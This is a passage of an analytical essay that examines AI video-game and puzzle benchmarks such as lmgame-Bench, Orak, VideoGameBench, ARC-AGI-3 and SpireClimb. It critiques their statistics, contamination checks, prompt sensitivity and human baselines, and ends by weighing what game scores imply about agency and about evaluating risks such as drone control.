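The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. For GPT-4.1 it is

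1,778 / √3 ≈ 1,027.

The random player's standard deviation was 414, which gives a standard error of 239 if it also played three times. The standard error of the difference between the two players is then

√(1,027² + 239²) ≈ 1,054.

The scores for GPT-4.1 and random play differ by 1,139, which is only about one standard error. If GPT-4.1 were no better than random play, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance nearly four times in ten. With about ten runs each, the same difference would be two standard errors, the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously.

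The random baseline is uncertain too. An appendix to *lmgame-Bench* gives each model's distance from random play in standard deviations, and those figures imply that the random player averaged about 690 instead of 987. Llama 4 Maverick without the harness and o1 with it did worse than random play if the average was 987, but every model did better if it was about 690.

A small spread between runs doesn't always make a score trustworthy. Without the harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1,540 with a standard deviation of 22, so all three runs covered almost the same distance. The same obstacles probably stopped it each time, so its score is repeatable but gives little information about how the model would handle the rest of the game.

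*lmgame-Bench* lists Mario's high variance as a remaining limitation, attributes its small number of runs to the cost of the newest models, and calls its statistical tests "preliminary".

Park and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at Mario, but as few as three at other games in Orak. In *StarCraft II*, GPT-5 scored 25 with a standard deviation of 50, which fits one win in four games, while GPT-4o scored 100. This gap could be due to chance. If GPT-4o also played four games and the two models were equally good, their five wins would still split this unevenly about one time in seven.

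### Scores at the floor

Many models' scores are too low to distinguish them. In *lmgame-Bench*, 40% of the runs failed to beat random play without the harness, and 13.3% failed with it. In the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, seven of the ten models that accept images scored zero without the harness, and four still did with it.

Some models did much worse than random play. In the number puzzle *2048*, the random player scored 100, while GPT-4o scored 70, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58 and Llama 4 Maverick 45. The scale is logarithmic, so 100 stands for about 1,000 points in the game and 45 for about 22.

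The scoring rules probably explain this. The models seem to have failed mostly by repeating moves, and the test ends after ten turns in a row that leave the board unchanged, so it ends early for a model that keeps pushing in a blocked direction. A random player soon picks a move that works. Adding only a memory of earlier moves, with comments on them, raised all three models' scores to between 98 and 107, while adding only an exact text version of the board raised them to between 66 and 74.

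The argument for the harness is that a test on which most models score zero measures almost nothing, so it makes sense to raise their scores above zero. The evidence that the harness does this is weakest for Mario, where the average gain was 289. Chance alone would produce a change at least that large 18% of the time. More than half of the total gain came from a single run by o3, and without o3 the average gain falls to 156.

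In the other five games the gain was significant at the usual 5% level, but three of them only just passed, with p-values between 4.2% and 4.9%. Testing six games makes it more likely that at least one gain will look significant by chance. A strict correction for this would lower the threshold to 0.8%, and only *Candy Crush* would still pass.

### What a 0% leaves out

A model scores 0% in VideoGameBench if it doesn't reach the first checkpoint, which can come long after the start. The researchers may also have stopped the run early. The official rules let a model restart after losing and keep playing for up to 20 times the length of the walkthrough. To save money, Zhang and colleagues used stricter rules in their own experiments, ending a run when the model lost all its lives, stayed on the same screen for more than 100 steps, or spent $30 without reaching a new checkpoint. Gemini 2.0 Flash's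 run of *Doom II*, which scored 0%, cost one cent. The attempt was very short, so we can't tell from the score whether the model would have learned from losing.

Zhang and colleagues rely on single runs and conclude that the results vary little, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero every time when it played *Doom II* and the puzzle game *The Incredible Machine* five more times each. But the score stays at zero until the model reaches the first checkpoint, so it doesn't show how much the runs differ before that point. A model with a 45% chance of reaching the checkpoint would still miss it in all five runs about one time in 20.

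The claim that every model got stuck near the beginning is solid, and the better evidence for it is the progress measured by hand. In real time, no model got more than about 5% of the way through any of the seven public games.

The ranking of the models is much less reliable, because it changes with the scoring method and the games included. On the official score, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied at 0.48%, about five times GPT-4o's 0.09%. On the finer scores, Claude had 1.07%, GPT-4o 1.05% and Gemini 1.00%. Much of GPT-4o's relative gain came from *Civilization*, where the researchers call the estimates very noisy. Without that game, Gemini has 1.14%, Claude 1.10% and GPT-4o 0.90%.

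### Levels and scripts the models may have seen

Contamination means that a game's levels, scripts or solutions were in a model's training data. It would normally raise scores, so it can't explain why models fail at famous games. But when a model succeeds, contamination could make us mistake its memory for skill.

*lmgame-Bench* tested whether models remember the opening level of *Super Mario Bros.* The researchers shuffled the level's first ten frames and asked six models to restore the order, 15 times each. The best model, o3, was 31% accurate, compared with 9% for a random order. Models that ordered the frames better also tended to rank higher in the benchmark. The correlation was 0.71, but with six models it would have to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The researchers concluded that visual memory of the level doesn't appear to be a major factor.

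Six models are too few to rule out contamination. A significant correlation wouldn't have proved it either, because a model with good vision can put the frames in order by following how Mario and the scenery move.

A second test is more convincing. Five models described the level in words, and a program compared their descriptions with one from a fan wiki. The closest, again o3's, had a similarity of 0.75. The wiki's own descriptions of the first and second levels had a similarity of 0.84, so its description of the first level was closer to its description of the second than to any model's description of the first. The wiki's consistent writing style may explain part of this, but o3 also got details wrong, such as describing two pipes where the wiki has three. Even a model that remembered the level perfectly, and so knew where the pits are, would still have to press the button at the right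 time.

Memory is far more useful in the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*, where anyone who knows the script knows which evidence to present. Eleven models tried to write out the evidence and cross-examinations from the first two cases. Models whose versions were closer to the real script tended to do better in the game, with a correlation of 0.77.

The researchers then replaced the names of people and objects with neutral labels, reworded the background, and told the models to forget the game and reason from the evidence. Among six models tested before and after these changes, the correlation between similarity to the script and game score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 and was no longer significant.

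The paper's claim that the correlation "disappears" is too strong. A correlation of 0.62 is still large, and with six models a drop of this size could easily be due to chance. The wording in the 2026 slides for *lmgame-Bench* is more careful: the drop "suggests a reduction in memorization effects".

The original correlation may also exaggerate the role of memory, because stronger models tend to both remember more and reason better. The model o1 scored highest in the game but came only fourth in similarity to the script. As further evidence that the changes worked, the paper reports that ratings of the models' reasoning predicted the new ranking well, but those ratings came from o3, which was one of the six models.

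Fujinuma and colleagues compared how models did in *Pokémon* and in *Tuxemon*, a similar open-source game that far less has been written about. In both games, models spent 200 rounds editing a working list of button presses to reach the first gym sooner. The best improvement was 24.4% in *Pokémon*, by Kimi K3, and 5.9% in *Tuxemon*, by GLM 5.3. Four of the eleven models never produced a version that reached the gym in *Tuxemon*. The ranking also changed. Kimi K3 made no improvement in *Tuxemon*, and Inkling-Small rose from last place in *Pokémon* to third in *Tuxemon*.

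The researchers infer that the models knew *Pokémon* from their training data. They argue that a difference in difficulty might explain the smaller gains but would not easily explain the new ranking.

The starting runs weren't equally good, however. Claude Opus 5 produced the *Pokémon* run by playing live, and its whole team was defeated twice. Kimi K3 made its large gain by avoiding one of those defeats. The *Tuxemon* run was a scripted route, which may have left less time to save. The paper also shows only one series of edits per model in each game, so luck could have changed the ranking. The comparison would be much stronger with several series per model and starting runs that wasted similar amounts of time. SpeedrunBench also pairs *Super Mario Bros.* with *SuperTux*, which would be the more useful comparison for platform games.

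Keeping games private is a simpler protection. VideoGameBench keeps three games secret for this purpose, but nearly all the scores on its public games were zero as well, so comparing the two sets couldn't show much about any advantage from memory. *AI GameStore* (2026), which adapts existing games into a large collection of new ones, publishes only 10% of them and keeps the rest for testing.

### The wording of the prompt

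A model's score can also depend on how the researchers describe the game. To measure this, *lmgame-Bench* had two graduate students each write a prompt for *2048* and compared the results. To reduce the difference, the researchers then had five language models take turns rewriting each prompt in up to 20 steps, and chose the version with the best average score across the tested models.

The table shows the gap in points between the two prompts before and after this process. The standard errors come from the spread across the three runs for each score.

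| Model | Gap, original prompts | Standard error | Gap, rewritten prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 219 | 406 | 145 | 315 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 389 | 566 | 142 | 248 |
| o4-mini | 752 | 842 | 469 | 642 |

After the prompts were rewritten, the gaps between their scores shrank by 34% to 64%, which the paper presents as reduced prompt sensitivity. But every gap, before and after, is smaller than its standard error, so the two original prompts may have been equally good, with no sensitivity to reduce. For Claude and o4-mini, the prompt that scored lower before the rewriting scored higher than the other afterwards, as one would expect if the differences were mostly luck.

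Another experiment in the same paper gives much better evidence that prompts matter, and suggests that a prompt that helps in one game can hurt in another. The researchers tested a small Qwen model on 256 simplified puzzles of each type, with and without an instruction to write out its reasoning first. Dropping the instruction raised its success rate in *Sokoban* from 11.3% to 21.1%, but lowered it in the easiest version of *Tetris* from 9.0% to 1.6%. With this many puzzles, the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

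Prompts can also contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues disclose that their instructions for PC games described a red grid and blue dots on the screen to help aim the mouse, although neither was there. Their prompt for *Pokémon Crystal* describes the opening of an earlier game in the series, with the wrong town and the wrong creatures to choose from. These mistakes may have hurt the models' performance in those games, but they don't affect *Kirby*, which had its own instructions.

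### Who the human players were

Whether a model plays below human level depends on which people it is compared with. Park and colleagues used three novices, who all finished the Mario level, so a larger group would probably still be far ahead of the models on that game. In *Street Fighter III*, however, the novices averaged 20 points with a standard deviation of 20, while o3-mini and the largest Llama model averaged 33. Three novices are too few to show how well people usually play a game like that.

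*AI GameStore* recruited 106 people online, with an average age of about 39. Each played ten games once, for two minutes per game, so they had almost no practice. According to *VISTA* (2026), GameWorld's human scores came from two computer science graduate students, who each attempted all 170 tasks.

*Game2Player* (2026) counted only each participant's first attempt at a task. The 15 participants made 69.4% progress on average and completed 51.8% of the tasks. They played in real time, while the game paused for the models at every step. The paper therefore treats the human score as a reference for first-time play rather than as an upper limit on what people can do.

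Some human baselines leave out the weaker players. The ARC-AGI-3 study was unusually large, with 486 members of the public and ten first-time players per game. But the organisers kept a game only if at least two people finished every level, and they based the standard for each level only on people who completed it. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) had 21 to 30 students play each game, with a bonus for the highest scores, and compared the models with the top one, three or five of them. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 25 players will typically score about two standard deviations above the average. A model could therefore beat most of the students and still be well behind this "human" score.

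SpeedrunBench uses the most demanding human baseline, world records that people set after years of practice. That is reasonable for a test of how fast a game can be finished, but a model that takes four times as long as the record may still be faster than most players.

Poor reporting of human scores is common outside games too. *HumanVQA* reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests made up of questions about images. About half (51.5%) had no human score, and another 27.7% gave one without saying how many people took part. Without such details, it is impossible to judge how much a human score would change with different people, although the review points out that missing details don't prove the studies themselves were bad.

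### What Mario scores have in common with other tests

If a platform game measures a separate ability, results on other tests should be poor at predicting who does well in it. *lmgame-Bench* checked this with eight models and 20 existing tests. It predicted each model's rank in a game from its ranks in five areas, *R*₁ to *R*₅ (language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding):

predicted rank = *w*₀ + *w*₁*R*₁ + … + *w*₅*R*₅.

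The researchers chose the weights *w* that best fitted the actual ranks, without allowing any area to count against a model. The correlation between predicted and actual ranks was 0.93 for *Sokoban* but only 0.295 for Mario.

The *Sokoban* figure is less impressive than it looks, because the formula has six adjustable numbers and the researchers fitted it to only eight models, then measured its accuracy on the same eight. Without the restriction on the weights, fitting the formula to random ranks would typically give a correlation of about 0.85. The restriction lowers that correlation, so the *Sokoban* result probably reflects some real connection, but measuring its strength would require testing the formula's predictions on new models.

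(The paper's list of the models' ranks also puts GPT-4o first and o3 seventh in a mathematics contest, which can't be right. The ranks make sense if the columns follow the order in which the text names the models, so the headings are probably wrong and the analysis may be unaffected.)

The low figure for Mario could mean that the game requires an ability the other tests don't measure, such as timing. But the same formula did even worse for *2048* (0.248), a puzzle in which nothing moves until the player acts. With a different choice of areas, including other puzzles, the figure for *2048* rose to 0.73 while Mario's fell to 0.22, which is some evidence that Mario does require such an ability.

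Noise is the simpler explanation. Eight models played Mario three times each with the harness, and the eight average scores had a standard deviation of 319. Given how much each model's runs varied, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 435 even if all the models were equally good. Results on other tests can't predict a ranking that is mostly due to chance. *lmgame-Bench* left Mario out of its main comparison between tests because of the high variance.

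The Mario test in Orak is much less noisy, since each model had 20 attempts. Across the 15 models that Park and colleagues tested, the correlation between a model's Mario score and its average rank over all twelve games is about 0.8. Models that did better overall therefore usually did better at Mario too, which also suggests that noise caused the low figure in *lmgame-Bench*. The comparison isn't perfect, because Orak's models received exact positions and chose only the height of each jump, and because they included some very small models.

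Even a high correlation would mean only that better models tend to get further than weaker ones, not that general ability is enough to finish the level. In Orak, the best model still fell far short of the flag.

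## What game scores say about agency

Agency is the capacity to pursue a goal over many steps while adjusting to what happens. People often treat a model's score in a platform game as a sign of how much agency it has. How well the score indicates agency depends on which parts of agency the game requires.

An agent has to keep its goal in mind, plan, remember what has happened, explore what it doesn't know, correct its errors and act in time. An ordinary level of a game like *Super Mario Bros.* requires some of these six abilities much more than others.

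| Part of agency | What a platform level requires |
|---|---|
| Holding a goal | Very little, since the goal is nearly always to keep going right |
| Planning | A few seconds ahead, from one safe landing to the next |
| Remembering | How things were moving a moment ago, and where the last attempt failed |
| Exploring | Little, because there is usually one way to go |
| Correcting errors | Mostly between attempts, because a missed jump is often fatal |
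| Acting in time | Almost constantly |

Park and colleagues had eight people rate how much each game in Orak requires each of seven abilities, on a scale from 1 to 3. The raters thought that *Super Mario* and *Street Fighter III* require spatial reasoning and rule following more than planning or understanding long texts. They thought the detective games *Ace Attorney* and *Her Story* mainly require long-text understanding and logic. But *lmgame-Bench* lists goal-directed planning among the abilities that Mario tests. Both can be right, because a Mario level needs only a short plan.

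### Made for people

Zhang and colleagues argue that video games are a broad test because designers make them for people to learn. A good designer relies on what new players already assume, for example that a ledge will hold their weight, that spikes hurt and that a key opens a door somewhere. Psychologists call such assumptions inductive biases, because they push a learner towards some explanations before it has much evidence. A player who shares them can pick up a game in minutes instead of discovering everything by trial and error. A model's results over many games should then show how many of these assumptions it shares.

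A sceptic can reply that quick reactions are also among the abilities people share, and that they decide most of the score in a platform game. Writing software or planning a study, by contrast, never requires pressing a button within a quarter of a second. Designers use timing freely because people are good at it, so platform games will be hard for any system that thinks well but slowly.

Zhang and colleagues' side can reasonably answer that people also built offices, websites and roads for other people, so a system without human assumptions will get into trouble there too. But this is an argument for testing models on games in general. It gives no reason to prefer games in which timing matters so much unless a model weak in one part of agency is also weak in the others, which isn't true of current models.

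### Puzzles with no instructions

Unlike in a platform game, nothing changes in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, until the player acts. The designers wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells, and gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The foundation's paper on the games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), divides agentic intelligence into exploration, modelling (working out how the world behaves), goal-setting, and planning and execution.

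The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, but they rely on some very basic assumptions: that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals of their own. These overlap with the assumptions Zhang and colleagues have in mind, so the test keeps much of what they value in video games without requiring quick reflexes.

It also leaves little to luck. The designers ran a random player for a million steps to check that it could not beat any level after the first. In *Super Mario Bros.*, by contrast, a random player may cover almost a third of the opening level.

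The scoring is unusual and makes low scores easy to misread. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent for such games, gives the formula. Level *l* has weight *l*, so later levels count for more. If a game has *L* levels and the agent finishes the first *k*, the score is the smaller of

(1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *L*)

and

Σ *l* × min(1.15, (*h*ₗ/*a*ₗ)²) / (1 + 2 + … + *L*),

where the sum runs over the finished levels, *h*ₗ is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a*ₗ is the number the agent took. In a game with six levels, an agent that finishes only the first gets at most 1/21, or 4.8%. An agent that finishes all six but takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. With ten times as many actions, it gets 1%.

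In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Progress since then has been very fast, and a good part of it came from giving models better memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for GPT-5.6 with a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning from turn to turn and condensed the history when it grew long. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

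GPT-6 Astra's results in September show the same effect, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the "provider adapter" also preserves its reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
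| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and the winner of the foundation's own competition had scored 72.56%.

Memory, one of the six parts of agency, depends heavily on the harness. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly at these puzzles, but that wouldn't show they couldn't plan.

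Extra reasoning also helped Astra much more on ARC-AGI-3 than in Aggarwal and Welleck's real-time minigames, where it made little difference. In the standard harness, raising effort from medium to maximum added 24 points and cut the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because Astra needed fewer actions. Scoring on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the number of actions, not on thinking time, whereas in a platform game time spent thinking hurts performance and a few wasted presses usually don't.

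AI companies may have trained their models on similar puzzles after March. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests. When its staff tried one of those tests on Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the test's number code for colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Astra's scores come from games that the foundation doesn't release, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them, but it may have practised a lot on games of the same type. Even if it did, it can work out the rules and goal of a new game of this kind in very few moves, which is a large part of what people mean by agency.

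### A long card game

*Slay the Spire* requires more planning. The player climbs a tower, fights with a deck of cards and picks new cards after each fight, so a poor early choice can lose a fight much later. Nothing happens in the game until the player makes a move. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) presents SpireClimb, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models play the game by clicking on the screen.

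A few months earlier, the leading models could barely beat the game. Now they win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs at that setting. At the hardest, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% and Astra 17%, while the other models win almost none. The best human players win an estimated 85%.

*Slay the Spire* came out nearly a decade ago, and the models know a lot about it, so Epoch AI tried the 2026 sequel. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's (top players win about 95%), so the two figures don't show that Astra plays the sequel better. But its wins in the sequel make it unlikely that its results in the original came only from remembered advice.

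Reaction time played no part in the drop from 98% to 17%, so slow answers can't explain every failure of the models in games. Astra plans well enough to win when the game allows some mistakes, but not nearly as well as an expert when it allows few.

### Thirty rounds of a board game

Exploring and correcting errors matter most when a player tries the same thing many times. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested this in July with *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure game played almost entirely with cards. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played its opening part up to 30 times. They could take notes and were told that only the last fifth of the games would count.

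A sensible player would use the early games to experiment, especially with the deck. There are 32 broad types of deck, and the best possible score with the strongest deck may be twice that with the weakest. The models experimented little, and each used its favourite type in 50% to 100% of its practice games. They also repeated the tactical mistake of chasing objectives while enemies wore them down, and their scores didn't improve.

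Epoch AI guessed that the models' first games were better than those of many inexperienced people. The models could follow a complicated rulebook and pursue objectives over a long game, but they didn't learn from their losses. A strategy guide at first added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially over ten games. The weakness Epoch AI found in July was real, but it was specific to the models tested then and not inevitable for slow thinkers in general.

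### GPT-6 Astra on six tests

The Remote Labor Index is a useful check on game scores because it uses real paid work. Agents receive freelance projects, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

Astra has taken enough of these tests to allow a comparison within one model.

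| Test | Does the task wait? | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | Yes | 99.9% | Median person needs more actions on 96% of levels |
| *Slay the Spire*, easiest | Yes | 98% | |
| *Slay the Spire*, hardest | Yes | 17% | About 85% (top players) |
| Remote Labor Index | Yes | About 21% | |
| Aggarwal and Welleck's minigames, paused | Yes | 75% | |
| The same minigames in real time | No | 9% | 45% (one person, 20 games) |

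The percentages measure different things, so averaging them makes no sense. But they range from 9% to nearly 100% for the same model, and knowing one would help little in guessing the rest.

The sceptic about reflexes is right about the last two rows, where the running clock accounts for most of the difference. The Remote Labor Index fits that view less well, because its freelance projects don't require quick reactions and Astra still fell short of a professional on about four in five.

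Epoch AI found something similar when it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, according to Mantell and Stewart. Each model got one attempt per task and about as much background as a new employee would. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 roughly tied for first, but no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but badly at designing informative experiments and interpreting results.

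One likely reason for the gap is feedback. A level of ARC-AGI-3 ends when the player wins, and *Slay the Spire* shows at once whether a fight went well, but an experiment can be badly designed without anything on the screen changing. Neither these games nor platform games test whether an agent notices, without being told, that its work isn't good enough.

### From pushing boxes to shopping

If games and ordinary tasks require some of the same abilities, training a model on games should improve it at other tasks. *lmgame-Bench* tested this by training a model with reinforcement learning on simple games. Training on the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban* raised the model's score from 7.0 to 19.1 on WebShop, an imitation online shop in which an agent must find and buy a suitable product. The *Sokoban* training didn't improve the model's grade-school mathematics. The paper also reports gains on Blocksworld,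 a planning task about stacking blocks.

One would expect this pattern if the training taught the model to act in steps and take account of what each step did. In both *Sokoban* and a web shop, the model acts, sees a changed situation and acts again, whereas a school mathematics problem gives all its information at the start. Alternatively, the model may only have become better at giving valid commands over many turns. That would also help in a shop and not in mathematics, but it would be a much smaller gain in agency.

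The small models that Park and colleagues trained on recorded play from Orak improved on mathematics and on web tasks, including WebShop. The most likely reason is that the recordings contain the written reasoning of stronger models such as GPT-4o. In one example from the training data, Mario's last action did not change his position, and the small model has to learn to point this out and suggest a better action. A model that learns this habit could use it on almost any task, but it would be learning from GPT-4o at least as much as from the games.

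Neither experiment shows that training on timed jumps improves a model's performance on other tasks. *Sokoban* has no clock, and Orak's training mixed *Super Mario* with eleven other games. The correlation between Mario scores and other scores doesn't show this either, since a generally stronger model can do better on both. To test this, researchers would have to train one copy of a model only on platform games and another only on puzzles, then compare the two on tasks such as WebShop.

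### From a bad score to weak agency

Suppose that getting through a game requires all six parts of agency, and that a model manages them with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₆. If the six are independent,

pass rate = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆.

A pass rate of 9% could come from a model that is perfect in five parts and succeeds 9% of the time in the sixth, or from one that succeeds about 67% of the time in every part, since 0.67⁶ is about 0.09. The first model has one severe weakness, which a fast program might repair, while the second is mediocre throughout and would be a poor agent at almost anything.

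A low platforming score alone isn't enough to infer weak agency. For Astra, further evidence points to a specific weakness in timing. It passes 75% of the same minigames when they pause, so the other abilities those games require can't together be much worse than that.

Low game scores were better evidence of weak agency for the models of 2025. Many of them did no better when the game paused, and some of their mistakes had nothing to do with timing. Llama 4 Maverick kept walking into a wall, and GPT-4o erased its notes. Such failures to correct errors and to remember would have caused problems in office work too. Anyone judging agency from a failed game should look at how the model failed before looking at the score.

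### From a finished game to strong agency

By the same formula, a high score seems far more informative. If a model passes 90% of the time, each part that the game requires must work at least 90% of the time. But this applies only to those parts, at the difficulty the game demands, and only if the model supplied them itself. Earlier successes don't meet the last condition, because the *Portal* setup stopped the game clock for Astra and the *Pokémon Blue* setup gave Gemini a map.

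A game score is evidence of general agency only if the player is a general-purpose system that hasn't practised the game extensively. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes training a program of the same name from scratch on a desktop computer for about a month, during which it played 13.8 million games of *Slay the Spire*, or roughly five a second. The program then won 90 of 100 games at the hardest setting with one of the game's characters, which is on a par with the best people and more than four times the rate of any general-purpose model. It plans superbly within this one card game but can do nothing outside it.

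A run of *Minecraft* in October 2026 meets that condition much better. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four copies of the model into a new, randomly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. Nobody assigned roles or wrote game logic for them. The agents controlled their characters by writing programs for Mineflayer, a standard software library for *Minecraft* bots, and coordinated through the game's chat and a shared memory. They won after 27 hours, 14 minutes and 2,783 programs.

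It's hard to see how a system could do this without holding a goal, planning, remembering and correcting errors. Getting to the dragon takes a long series of steps, each needing materials from earlier ones, and the agents had to repair their own programs and recover one another's lost belongings. They divided up the work using only 229 chat messages in total.

The agents died 605 times, however, or about once every 11 minutes each. The formula above covers a single attempt, and a player who can always come back may finish a game despite being bad at something it requires. The timing of the run suggests that the agents were bad at fighting. The team started with no equipment and reached the dragon's realm in 13 hours and 33 minutes. It then took another 13 hours to destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon, which is the stage where the fighting happens, though some of that time may have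 gone into replacing lost equipment.

KradleBench, a set of *Minecraft* tasks from November 2026, supports the same conclusion. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but a human expert was far ahead in combat.

The finished *Minecraft* run supports the claim of strong agency, if agency doesn't include quick control of a character in danger. The evidence would be stronger with more runs, and with a game that people have written less about.

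### Robots, drones and other risks

A model's failure to get past the first few enemies in *Super Mario Bros.* is weak evidence that it is harmless. Harm done through a computer, such as breaking into a network or running a fraud, depends most on patience, planning and a good memory, which a platform level barely tests. The person doing it can usually take several seconds over each step. Faldor and colleagues compare the demands of their *Minecraft* run to those of complex software engineering.

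Zhang and colleagues write that progress on their games may carry over to "controlling autonomous robots and drones", and that tests of this kind will be important for monitoring the potential for harmful behaviour in the real world. They don't test whether progress carries over, but it is plausible, since a drone has to deal with moving obstacles and can't pause the world while a model computes its next action. For such machines, a model's real-time score matters more than its score when the game is paused for it.

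But that score can give false reassurance if the model has to choose every button press itself. Ordinary flight software would keep a drone level and leave the model to choose where to go, much as Astra's own programs handled the timing in some of the real-time minigames. An evaluator who wants to know what a model could do with a drone should test it with such fast software, because anyone who meant harm would use it too.

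Deaths also matter more outside a game. A team that loses a character about every three minutes can still beat *Minecraft*, but a team that lost drones at that rate would soon have none left. Evaluators should therefore report how often a model succeeds on its first attempt as well as whether it eventually succeeds. Reporting first attempts isn't a complete safeguard, since a model could make its mistakes while practising in a simulator.

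Epoch AI pointed out in July that if a model can learn on the job, a test before release may miss dangerous abilities it picks up later. At the time, Epoch saw little sign of such learning in *Earthborne Rangers*. Three models now improve at the game with practice almost as much as people do, so evaluators have good reason to let a model practise and then measure what it can do.
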